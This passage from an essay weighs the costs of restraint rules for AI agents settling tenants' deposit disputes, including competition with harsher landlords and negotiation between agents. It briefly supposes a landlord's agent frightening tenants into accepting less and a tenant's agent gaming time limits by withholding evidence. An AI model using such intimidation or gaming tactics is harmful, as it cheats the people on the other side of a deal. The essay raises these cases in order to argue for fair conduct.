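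Even with openness, restraint can cost the company money. Moving a typical settlement from $109 to $600 would cost it $491. If it owes the tenant that money, it has lost nothing it was entitled to keep. But if the dispute is honest and the company is right about the floors, the $491 is a real loss, and a pension fund that owns the building could reasonably object. The rules on honesty and delay mostly avoid this problem because they don't require the company to pay a claim it believes is false. The rule on effort, however, forces it to decide sooner, sometimes with weaker evidence than it would like.

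### Competing with agents that show no restraint

A company that follows these rules may have a rival that doesn't. In the earlier example, a company that could frighten its tenants into taking $400 instead of $600 saved $200 on nearly all of them. Over time, the harsher landlord could charge slightly lower rents and take business from the fairer one.

The $200 loss may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's agents gained almost nothing from ruthless instructions when they traded books for coworkers, though this may not apply to landlords, who have more power over tenants than coworkers have over each other. At a rent of $1,200 a month, or $40 a day, the company would recover the $200 if a good reputation helped it fill the apartment five days sooner. Few people ask about a landlord's handling of deposits before they rent, so somebody would have to publish that information. Certification could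 do this if it tested how agents treat the other side as well as how well they serve their clients.

Limiting its own demands is riskier for the company's agent when the tenant has an agent too. If the company's agent has to decide after six hours' worth of demands, the tenant's agent could hold back an awkward photograph until the time was up. It could also take a second to answer a demand that the rule counts as an hour of her time. The limits on time and contact exist because people get tired, so there is little reason to keep them when agents do the work on both sides. The company should also be able to drop them if the other side lies or floods it with messages.

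An agent can keep its limit secret, doubt what it hears and refuse a bad offer without lying, so honesty doesn't need the same exception. *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans, too* quotes Anthropic's request that Claude be courteous to other AI agents that aren't its principals, but Claude can be polite to the tenant's agent without believing what it says.

If honest companies keep losing business to harsh ones, voluntary rules won't last, and the companies that want to follow those rules will have a reason to support a law that binds everyone.
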